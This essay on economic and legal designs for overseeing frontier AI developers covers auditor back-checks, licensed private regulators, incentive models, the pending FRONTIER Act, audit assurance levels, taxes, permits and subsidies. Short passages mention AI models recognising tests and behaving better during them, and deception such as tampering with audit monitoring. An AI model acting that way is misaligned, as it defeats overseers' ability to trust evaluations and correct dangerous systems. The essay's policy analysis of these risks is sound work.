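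A cheap back-check is the hardest condition to meet. In Gujarat, an engineer could take another sample from the same pipe a few days later, and a full year's audit of a plant cost about $800. Repeating METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic's research would take a second team with similar skills and access, and the two teams might disagree even if both were honest.

Random checks also deter less when there are few audits. A Gujarat team with 15 plants made 45 visits a year. If each visit had a 20% chance of a back-check, the team was almost certain to face at least one. At the same rate, an AI auditor that examined four models a year would have a 41% chance of facing none. The government could re-examine every audit instead, but it would need most of the expertise it had hoped to buy from private auditors.

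A back-check would also have to catch models that behave better during tests. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters just for that day, much as Volkswagen's cars turned on their emission controls for an official test. Unannounced back-checks made that harder. But an AI model may recognise a test from its content, even if nobody at the company knows about the visit, so two honest auditors could get the same reassuring result and both be wrong.

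A regulator could also test the auditors, which would be cheaper than repeating whole audits. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the regulator could give auditors a model with a known hidden fault. An auditor that missed the fault, or found it and didn't report it, would lose future assignments, so the test would reveal incompetence as well as dishonesty. But the planted faults would have to resemble real ones closely, or auditors would learn to recognize the tests and do their best work only on those.

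## Licensed private regulators for AI

A government that tests auditors could also license them and revoke the license of any auditor that misses too much. This is the basis of a *regulatory market*, in which the government decides how safe AI must be and developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators.

### How a regulatory market works

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, first released the proposal in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. Their main example was attacks on the AI in commercial drones, and they suggested that industry could start the scheme voluntarily before governments took over its supervision. The 2026 article by Hadfield and Clark extends the idea to frontier models. The division of labour is the same in both:

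- The government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it.
- Each developer must hire a licensed regulator and pay its fees, but can switch to another.
- The private regulator chooses its own methods, which might include written rules, fines or software that monitors the developer's systems.
- The government checks the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

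Hadfield and Clark present licensed private regulators as an answer to two deficits. The *technical deficit* is that officials struggle to turn broad aims into precise requirements for a technology that changes quickly. China has written precise requirements. One of its standards requires a developer to compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. But a developer can easily game this test because it compiles the questions itself.

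The *democratic deficit* arises when governments leave the details to industry bodies. An engineering committee that defines bias in an AI system is partly deciding what counts as discrimination, which legislators and courts normally decide. In a regulatory market, elected governments would make such choices, and private companies would decide only how to carry them out.

Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. It would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would then decide which testing companies' methods justify high confidence that a model can't give such help, and would keep reviewing those methods as attacks improved. Hadfield and Clark expect the guaranteed demand for testing to attract investors and engineers to safety testing, much as demand for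 AI has attracted them to AI development.

In theory, private regulators compete on cost and convenience but not on strictness, because all of them must achieve the government's outcome to keep their licences. This works only if the government can measure the outcome. Car accidents are common enough to measure, but AI catastrophes are too rare to show which regulators are doing their job. Suppose a careful regulator approves models that each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, while a lax one approves models with a 1 in 1,000 risk. If the lax regulator approves ten models a year, it has a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophes in ten years. It can also charge less than the careful one because it spends less on testing.

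Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. To prevent this, they rely mainly on government audits and a credible threat to revoke licences. They also hope that regulators will expose cheating by rival regulators, and that officials will find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than a thousand AI companies. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a government that licensed ten regulators for them would have more organisations to supervise than if it inspected the developers itself. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators.

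They also warn that the scheme fails if governments neglect their part. Credit rating agencies, for example, had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis and were protected from liability for their mistakes. A regulatory market also needs public money and technical staff, though perhaps less of both than direct regulation does.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Ball would make the scheme voluntary. A developer that passes a yearly audit by a licensed private body could not be sued for harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It would still be liable if a model escaped during internal testing, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

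Protection from misuse lawsuits is worth only as much as a developer would expect to pay without it. If a developer expects to pay $60 million a year in misuse claims, and certification requires $40 million of extra safeguards, it will join. If it expects to pay only $10 million because victims can rarely trace an attack to its model, it will stay out. Developers therefore have the least reason to join where liability is already weakest. Once a developer has joined, it no longer pays for misuse, so its incentive to prevent misuse depends on the certifier's standards. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those that cause less than $500 million of property damage.

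His main safeguard against lenient certifiers is a collective penalty. If a certifier is negligent, the government can revoke its licence, and all its clients then lose their protection. A developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax, even if its own models are safe.

Ball calls revoking a certifier's licence a "blunt instrument", intended only for serious misconduct, so mild leniency might go unpunished. Officials might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier used by most of the industry, because doing so would expose nearly every developer to lawsuits at once.

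### What to pay private regulators for

A government could also pay private regulators to check developers more carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of doing this.

In the model, AI companies race for a prize, and a company that neglects safety works faster but may cause a disaster. Private regulators first decide whether to spend one extra unit of money per company on good testing. High-quality regulators, which do, catch 60% of unsafe companies, while low-quality regulators catch none. A company that gets caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe one. The government can't tell high-quality and low-quality regulators apart, but the companies can, so some companies behave safely only when they face a high-quality regulator.

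The government can offer a *bounty* for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Or it can offer what Bova and colleagues call a *vigilant incentive*, which it pays to every regulator but takes back from those that miss unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, regulators make these profits:

| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality regulator | Bounty, low-quality regulator | Vigilant, high-quality regulator | Vigilant, low-quality regulator |
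|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a good regulator deters the behaviour it gets paid for catching. If companies were always unsafe, a bounty above 1.67 units would make good testing profitable. But companies would learn to behave safely whenever they faced a good regulator, which would then have its costs to cover and no bounties. Regulators would stop investing, and companies would return to unsafe behaviour. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), adds that spending more on bounties doesn't help, and that combining them with vigilant incentives makes the vigilant incentives less effective.

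A vigilant incentive rewards deterrence. In the last row of the table, the good regulator keeps its payment because its companies behave, while the poor one loses its payment because they don't. The payment has to satisfy

payment > extra cost of good testing / (1 − d²)

where d is the share of unsafe companies that a low-quality regulator catches. With an extra cost of 1, the payment must be above 1 if d is zero and above 1.33 if d is one-half.

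Even then, not every regulator invests in good testing. If all companies behave safely for a while, a low-quality regulator earns more (first row). Regulators then become complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, good testing pays off only when the payment exceeds about 2.8 units.

Vigilant incentives are most useful when society wants companies to be safe but the companies would rather take the risk. If an unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one, the payoffs in the underlying race model put the risk of disaster in these cases between

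1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

The range is 33% to 78% when s is 1.5, and 75% to 92% when s is 4. (The paper prints the inequalities the wrong way round, but its payoffs and graphs match these ranges.) In the model, safety rules count as over-regulation when the risk is below the range, so at four times the speed society would do better to accept a 50% risk of disaster.

That conclusion is strange because, in the basic model, a disaster harms only the company that causes it. Bova and colleagues also model disasters that harm outsiders. Once that harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern, and the government can justify larger payments and stricter testing.

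In the paper's comparison with direct regulation, a government agency that was equally good at catching unsafe companies would eliminate unsafe behaviour in the range where companies need deterring, while private regulators would nearly eliminate it. Private regulators still do better overall because they stop investing where they can't deter anyone, so they slow down fewer companies whose risks are worth taking. That advantage mostly disappears for catastrophic risks to the public.

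The main results assume 50 AI companies and 50 regulators. In the 2024 version, vigilant incentives work less well when the AI market is concentrated around ten companies, which is still more than the number of frontier developers today.

The least realistic assumption may be that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. If it discovers only a share q of these failures, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time. In the last row of the table, good testing is then more profitable than poor testing only if the payment multiplied by q is more than 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the failures. If it discovered only one in ten, the payment would have to be more than 10 units for testing that costs 1. Bova and colleagues recognise that their scheme requires a government that can monitor AI companies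 independently, but a government that could do this well would have less need of private regulators.

### From proposal to law

Recent American bills call licensed private regulators *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). The most ambitious is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

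The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own published safety plans. Those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

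The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The department would have to revoke the licence if the plan was misleading, if the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry or if its methods became obsolete.

The department would also have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This works much like a vigilant incentive, since an IVO keeps earning fees until the government finds a failure that the IVO should have caught. It also has the same weakness, because it depends on the department being able to find the failure.

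The bill's standard for adequate precautions is fairly weak, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the release example, two months of testing would have cost $200 million and removed an expected harm of $500 million. If the model's expected benefits were $2 billion, it could pass without the extra testing, even though the testing was worth doing.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws on AI audits and risk reporting, according to BillTrack50. Violating an emergency order could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million as well as criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk. A $10 million penalty would hardly deter a developer that stood to lose $200 million by waiting, so deterrence would depend mostly on the criminal charges.

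An earlier draft, from June 2026, would have protected IVOs from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Credit rating agencies had similar protection before the financial crisis.

States have tried voluntary versions. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut has passed a law creating a multi-year pilot scheme. AI Frontiers reports that the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has ordered a study.

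The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary and carries no penalties. According to a Reuters report of 3 December, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, its six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. In Gan's model of the accord, audits leave each developer with almost as much reason to hurry as before.

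| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government | Private regulator can impose fines or new requirements |
| Ball | Developer, if it opts in | Not specified | Government commission | Developer loses protection from misuse lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Department of Commerce | Corrective action, or suspension if the danger is imminent |
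| SB 813 (failed) | Developer, if it opts in | Developer | California's attorney general | No protection from lawsuits |
| Connecticut pilot | Company, if it opts in | Company | Consumer protection department | No certificate to use in court |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | No licensing authority | No penalty |

### How closely an auditor has to look

A licence doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. An auditor that spends three weeks testing a finished model learns much less than one that can read the developer's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI assurance levels* to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

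| Level | What auditors can examine | Time and cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal information | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to bring out |
| 2 | Samples of training records, computing records, safety decisions and staff interviews | Months, $1 million or more | Secret systems, sophisticated fraud and problems outside the samples |
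| 3 | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | All of this plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

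A developer could give its auditor a more cautious model than the one it sells. A level 1 auditor may have to trust the developer's claim that the two are the same. Level 2 auditors check by comparing the models' statistical patterns. They also repeat some of the developer's tests, which can expose a developer that reported only its best results. But a developer could train a dangerous model in secret. To rule that out, auditors would need to account for all of the developer's computing power, which they start to do at level 3.

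Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They say that audits at these levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch deliberate deception, but were not feasible when the paper came out in January 2026. They tentatively estimated that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if developers and governments invested heavily. For now, licensed auditors can do much more about carelessness than about deliberate cheating.

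Auditors need access that developers are reluctant to give and monitoring tools that don't exist yet, and these are bigger obstacles than money. Even METR's staff inside Anthropic have less access than a level 3 auditor, who could examine any system, including the design of the company's models.

Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically after important changes to a model, and want auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds information without good reason. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors. This new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

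They are less sure how to pay for it all. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that served only the few frontier developers would exceed that limit. Taking on other kinds of clients would leave it less time to specialise in frontier AI. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress toward such arrangements by the end of 2026.

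### Who should choose the referee

Under most of these schemes, developers would choose and pay their own checkers. The AI Frontiers essay objects to this and argues for compulsory insurance instead. The evidence from Gujarat and New York supports the objection, and New York's garages already had licences that the state could revoke.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published before the essay, argues that developers shouldn't be able to opt out of checks for catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI. For other harms to people and property, Fathom prefers a voluntary scheme that rewards developers with customers' trust, clearer legal treatment and easier access to insurance.

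Fathom also accepts that independence needs protecting. It criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors, because the auditors wouldn't need a government licence or have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. It is more favourable towards an Anthropic proposal that includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator.

When checks are compulsory, a developer can still choose the most lenient checker on the list. Compulsory checks may even make this problem worse, because a developer that volunteers for a check may want a strict one to impress its customers, while a developer that has to be checked may only want to pass.

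Fathom partly concedes this by saying that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. Yet it has welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would license competing organisations to carry out compulsory checks for catastrophic risk. Congress could keep the bill's licensing system but adopt the Gujarat remedy: the Department of Commerce would assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a common fund. The IVOs would then compete for the department's approval instead of the developers' business, so they would have less reason to be lenient, but also less reason to keep their prices down.

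## Taxes, tradable permits and subsidies

A licensed regulator has to decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Under a tax on harm, the developer can decide for itself, because it pays for whatever harm remains. Economists developed this idea mainly for pollution, where there is now good evidence about when it works.

### How a price on harm works

A *corrective tax* equals the external cost of what a company does. If a ton of pollution does $50 of harm to other people, the company pays $50 a ton, so it will make every cut in pollution that costs less than $50 a ton. With *tradable permits*, the government instead limits total pollution by issuing permits for a set number of tons, which companies can buy and sell.

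Suppose two factories each emit two tons of pollution, and the government wants to halve the total. One factory can cut its pollution for $20 a ton and the other for $80. If the government orders each to cut one ton, the cuts cost $100. If it instead gives each factory a permit to emit one ton, the first factory will cut both its tons for $40 and sell its permit to the second. A $50 tax on each ton would also lead the first factory to cut both tons, while the second would keep polluting and pay the tax.

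In the release example, a tax equal to the expected harm would be $500 million, so spending $200 million on more testing would be cheaper. The developer can afford the tax, so the judgment-proof problem disappears, and victims don't have to prove anything. But the government has to know about the fault. If the developer persuaded officials that the risk was 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the tax would be only $50 million, and the developer would release the model at once.

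### Choosing between a tax and permits

If a government knew exactly what it would cost companies to cut pollution, it could get the same result from a tax or from permits. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which is better when the government is unsure of that cost. If the government misjudges it, companies pollute more or less than intended under a tax, whereas permits fix the amount of pollution and the mistake changes the cost instead.

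Suppose the government wants to cut pollution by 10 million tons. It expects the last of those tons to cost $10, and each further million to cost $1 a ton more than the one before. It therefore sets a $10 tax. If cuts turn out to cost $4 a ton more than expected, companies will cut only 6 million tons, and if they cost $4 less, companies will cut 14 million. Whether that matters depends on how quickly the benefit of further cuts falls. Weitzman's formula is

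advantage of a tax over permits = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

where σ is the typical error in the estimated cost ($4), c is how steeply the cost of further cuts rises ($1), and b is how steeply their benefit falls. (Weitzman writes c as C″ and −b as B″.)

If every ton does the same harm, b is zero and the tax is better by $8 million on average, because companies cut more when cutting is cheap, which is what society wants. If the benefit of cutting another ton falls by $3 with each million tons cut, b is 3 and permits are better by $16 million, because missing the target does more damage than spending too much to hit it. When b equals c, the tax and the permits are equally good.

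Weitzman's extreme case is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights and waiting to see how many aircraft turn up would be foolish, since too few would mean disaster. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) later found that the same rule can hold for a single country when pollution crosses borders.

The rule favours a fixed limit if AI becomes much more dangerous past some threshold and the government knows roughly where that threshold is. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 10 and 100 units of some measure, the expected harm rises gradually across that range, and the advantage of a limit shrinks. A limit in the wrong place may also give no protection.

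### Pollution that a meter can record

The best-known permit market began in the United States in 1995 to reduce power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 generating units. Each plant had to measure its emissions continuously and pay a $2,000 fine for every ton it emitted without a permit. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that nearly every plant complied. Power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. By 2010 emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons.

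Estimates of the savings compared with conventional rules range from 15% to 90%. The cost was low partly by luck, because earlier railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. The market collapsed after court rulings and new regulations.

The sulphur market also shows how badly a government can misjudge harm. In some studies at the time, the expected benefits were about equal to the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Almost all the benefits came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which hardly anyone had anticipated. A tax based on the harm known in 1990 would probably have been far too low.

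A ton of sulphur dioxide also does more harm where more people breathe it, but every permit allowed one ton anywhere. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) estimates that trading raised health damage by $2.4 billion in 2002, because plants in the more crowded east bought permits from plants in the west. But it finds that the programme saved $200 million in costs and $170 million in health damage compared with a uniform standard for all plants.

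Better evidence of cause and effect comes from Surat, Gujarat. Some of the researchers behind the Gujarat audit experiment worked with the same state regulator to create a permit market for particulates. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, randomly assigned 162 coal-burning plants to the market and 156 to stay under the existing rules. All 318 plants had to install meters that recorded their emissions continuously.

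Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, while only 66% had met the old standards before the experiment. They emitted 20% to 30% less than the other plants. Trading doesn't account for all of this reduction, because the regulator had set a stricter limit than it realised and then tightened it further. The market cut the cost of achieving any given level of emissions by an estimated 11%.

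The rules left little room for cheating. Plants paid a deposit, and the regulator took fines out of it. If a meter stopped reporting, the regulator filled the gap with an estimate that became harsher as more data went missing. In an earlier trial, meters alone had no effect on pollution because the regulator couldn't legally use the readings to punish anyone.

### Reductions that someone has to estimate

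A carbon credit is supposed to represent one ton of greenhouse gas that somebody prevented. A company can buy credits to offset its own emissions. But no meter can record a ton that was never emitted, so the seller has to estimate what would have happened without the project:

credits = estimated emissions without the project − actual emissions − emissions the project pushed elsewhere

Suppose a project says that a forest would have lost 1,000 hectares without protection. The forest loses 200, so the project claims to have saved 800. If the forest would have lost only 300 without protection, the project saved 100 and claimed eight times that much, even though it measured the actual loss correctly.

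Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which account for about a fifth of all credits ever issued. They estimate that less than 16% of those projects' credits represented real reductions.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
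| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Giving households more efficient stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction found |

Outside auditors had checked these projects. Much of the overclaiming was gaming rather than cheating, since the rules let project developers choose favourable data and assumptions. Some chemical plants even produced more waste gas once they could earn credits by destroying it. Among the stove projects, a method that metered the stoves or their fuel had the lowest risk of overclaiming.

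The newest evidence on forests is similar. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. A few very large projects account for much of the excess, and the typical project claimed about four times as much as the evaluations supported. Project developers had compared their forests with areas that were easier to reach, and so more likely to lose trees, and had used models that predicted too much deforestation.

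Still, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues recommend that people without a financial stake assess the projects and issue credits only after comparing each forest with similar unprotected land. Such comparisons are possible because there are many other forests, but someone who claims to have prevented an AI catastrophe can't offer one.

### Taxing risky releases

AI risk is hard to measure, which makes it more like an avoided ton of carbon than a ton of sulphur dioxide. Weitzman noted that a price works badly when nobody can measure what it applies to. His example was a mine that pollutes nearby water. Officials can't measure how much pollution seeps into the ground, but they can easily check whether the mine has installed the right equipment.

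*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models a tax on AI releases, assuming that officials can measure the harm. Two developers choose when to release, and the first to release wins 70% of the market. Their systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. Without a tax, they release at time 0.38, while the best time for society is 2.64. A tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78, but this closes 54% of the gap in social welfare because the earliest safety improvements are the most valuable.

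Part of the gap remains under the tax because each developer still wants to be first, as in other race models. A minimum quality standard closes the whole gap, even without a tax, so officials who could measure safety well enough to tax it could do better by setting a standard. Qi also assumes that better models do less harm, but a more capable model may be more useful to criminals.

A developer could reduce the tax by hiding bad test results or by training its model for the test.

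### Taxing or capping computing power

Computing power is much easier to meter. Frontier developers train their models on many specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. A government could tax each unit of computing power or issue permits for a fixed total.

But computing power is only a proxy for danger. Chile had a similar problem with a permit market for particulates. Greenstone and colleagues explain that Chile couldn't measure emissions well, so its permits covered the capacity of a plant's boiler. A plant got no credit for running a filter or switching to a cleaner fuel. The market eventually ended, after many plants had switched to natural gas and boiler capacity had become an even worse guide to pollution.

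A tax on computing power would have the same weakness. Careful and careless developers would pay the same for models of the same size, so neither would gain by adding safeguards. The measure would also go out of date as algorithms improved. If developers could do twice as much with each unit of computing power, permits for 100 units would allow models that used to need 200.

The government could tax only the computing power used to make models more capable, but then it would have to know what each chip was doing. A developer could report this training as safety research or customer service. It could also divide a large training run among several companies, or rent chips in a country without the tax. A tax on all computing power would be harder to avoid, but would also make safety testing more expensive.

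A developer could also buy permits to keep them from its rivals. In Surat, no plant could hold more than 3% of all permits or one and a half times its original share, whichever was greater. If four AI developers started with a quarter each, the same rule would let two of them hold 75% between them. Surat's regulator also promised to sell unlimited permits at a maximum price, which protected plants from very high costs. A cap on computing power meant to prevent a catastrophe couldn't include that promise, because the richest developers would buy enough permits to exceed it.

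A cap could still help slow the race because, like the common rule in Gan's model, it would bind every developer at once. But it would be subject to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' warning about restricting computing power when there are only a few developers.

### Paying for safety research

Arbel prefers rewards to taxes, and calls this approach *catalytic regulation*. He argues that American politicians are more likely to accept rewards than taxes, and that rewards would help people discover which safety rules are worth having. One of his proposals is a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on, and hundreds of new drugs followed.

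To subsidize safety research, the government would have to distinguish it from other AI research. Arbel accepts that this is hard and wants audits. He also argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy to that work would make no economic sense.

A subsidy for safety research still has the problem that made carbon credits unreliable, because a developer can easily claim it for work it would have done anyway. Suppose a developer already spends $400 million a year on research that counts as safety, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $440 million. The government pays $88 million for $40 million of extra research. If the developer also relabels $200 million of other work as safety, such as training its models to follow instructions better, the government pays $128 million for the same $40 million of extra research.

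Paying only for increases in spending would avoid some of this waste. But a developer could then delay research to make next year's increase look larger, much as the chemical plants made extra gas to destroy. An orphan drug also has to win approval before a company can sell it, which lets outsiders see what the subsidy produced, but safety research has no equivalent test.

### Rewarding the use of certified AI

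Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using AI with a safety certificate. He compares this to tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products for American buyers. A credit for safe AI could likewise influence developers that American law can't reach.

A meter can show how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but testers can't yet reliably measure the qualities Arbel's certificate would cover, such as resistance to deceptive behaviour. The certificate would also be very valuable. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a 10% credit would be worth $1.7 billion a quarter if all its customers qualified. If a developer had a 1 in 10 chance of being punished for a false certificate, the penalty needed to deter cheating would have to exceed $17 billion for every quarter it kept the certificate.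 A credit would also make AI cheaper, so people would use more of it, and any danger that testers missed would spread further.

Arbel's patent proposal addresses a different problem, which is that rivals can copy a safety technique without paying for the research. The inventor would have to license the technique to everyone but could charge a modest royalty. This would reward techniques that others find useful, but a developer could describe a general training method as a safety technique to collect royalties on it.

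Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies that lead on safety priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and simpler regulatory procedures. A developer could keep its place in the charter by not reporting incidents, or by not looking for them. California already accuses OpenAI of keeping most of its testing incidents from the public, and the charter would give developers another reason to keep incidents secret. Simpler procedures are a particularly risky reward, because a developer that joined the charter by deception would face less scrutiny.

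## Direct government oversight and how it fails

A developer that applies for a tax credit or a place in Arbel's safety charter chooses what to reveal, but officials with legal powers can demand the rest, including internal test results. They can act on those results before anyone gets hurt and keep a dangerous model off the market. They can also impose the same rule on every developer, so a careful company doesn't fall behind its rivals. Customers, insurers and private auditors can do these things only if developers agree or the law gives them the power.

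But officials also depend on proxies for safety, and Volkswagen showed that companies can cheat them for years.

### When regulation works better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared the two approaches by asking who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

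Knowledge usually favours liability. A company that knows its own risks can choose precautions to match, while officials who can't tell companies apart have to set one standard for all of them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, weighed this advantage against the weaknesses of lawsuits. In the model, a company facing liability minimises

precautions + chance of accident × chance of being sued × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller)

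Suppose half of new AI models could do $100 billion of harm and the other half $900 billion. The chance of an accident is $1,000 divided by what the developer spends on precautions. Developers could pay for all the harm, but victims successfully sue in only one case out of four. The standard is set for the average harm of $500 billion. In millions of dollars:

| | Spending on the less dangerous model | Spending on the more dangerous model | Average cost, including expected harm |
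|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Liability alone | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| One standard for all | 22.4 | 22.4 | 44.7 |

The standard requires too much spending on the less dangerous model and too little on the other, but it still does better than liability. Liability would do better if victims won more than about 38% of the time. If they won half the time, liability alone would cost $42.4 million on average, and adding a legal minimum of $10 million would reduce that to $41.8 million. Shavell proves more generally that combining the two is best unless liability works perfectly, in which case regulation adds nothing, or works so badly that regulation alone does just as well.

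Regulation has two advantages over liability in dealing with AI catastrophes. Even a company worth $1.5 trillion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, and developers may escape lawsuits because victims may never learn which model a criminal used. It is less clear which approach is cheaper to run. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, points out that liability costs nothing to administer until harm occurs, although the legal system then spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Regulators must pay inspectors every year, but there are only a few frontier developers to inspect.

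The main weakness of AI regulation is that developers know much more than officials about their own models. But officials may know things that a developer doesn't, such as incidents at rival companies or secret intelligence about likely attackers. Shavell's model includes this case, in which regulation can correct companies that underestimate the danger.

### What the laws allow

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the broadest written powers. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks to society, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine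 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, as saying in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

So far, the Commission's only known enforcement against these developers has been to ask them questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

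California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't let the state block a release. California's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

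New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Whether the fines are large enough

In the release example, the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment) had to exceed $150 million to make honesty the better choice. The table uses the maximum fines for a developer with Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter, assuming the EU bases its fine on four such quarters.

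| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer takes to earn it | Largest gain it deters if 1 in 10 cheats gets punished | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $150 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | $100,000 | Certainty isn't enough for fewer than 150 violations |
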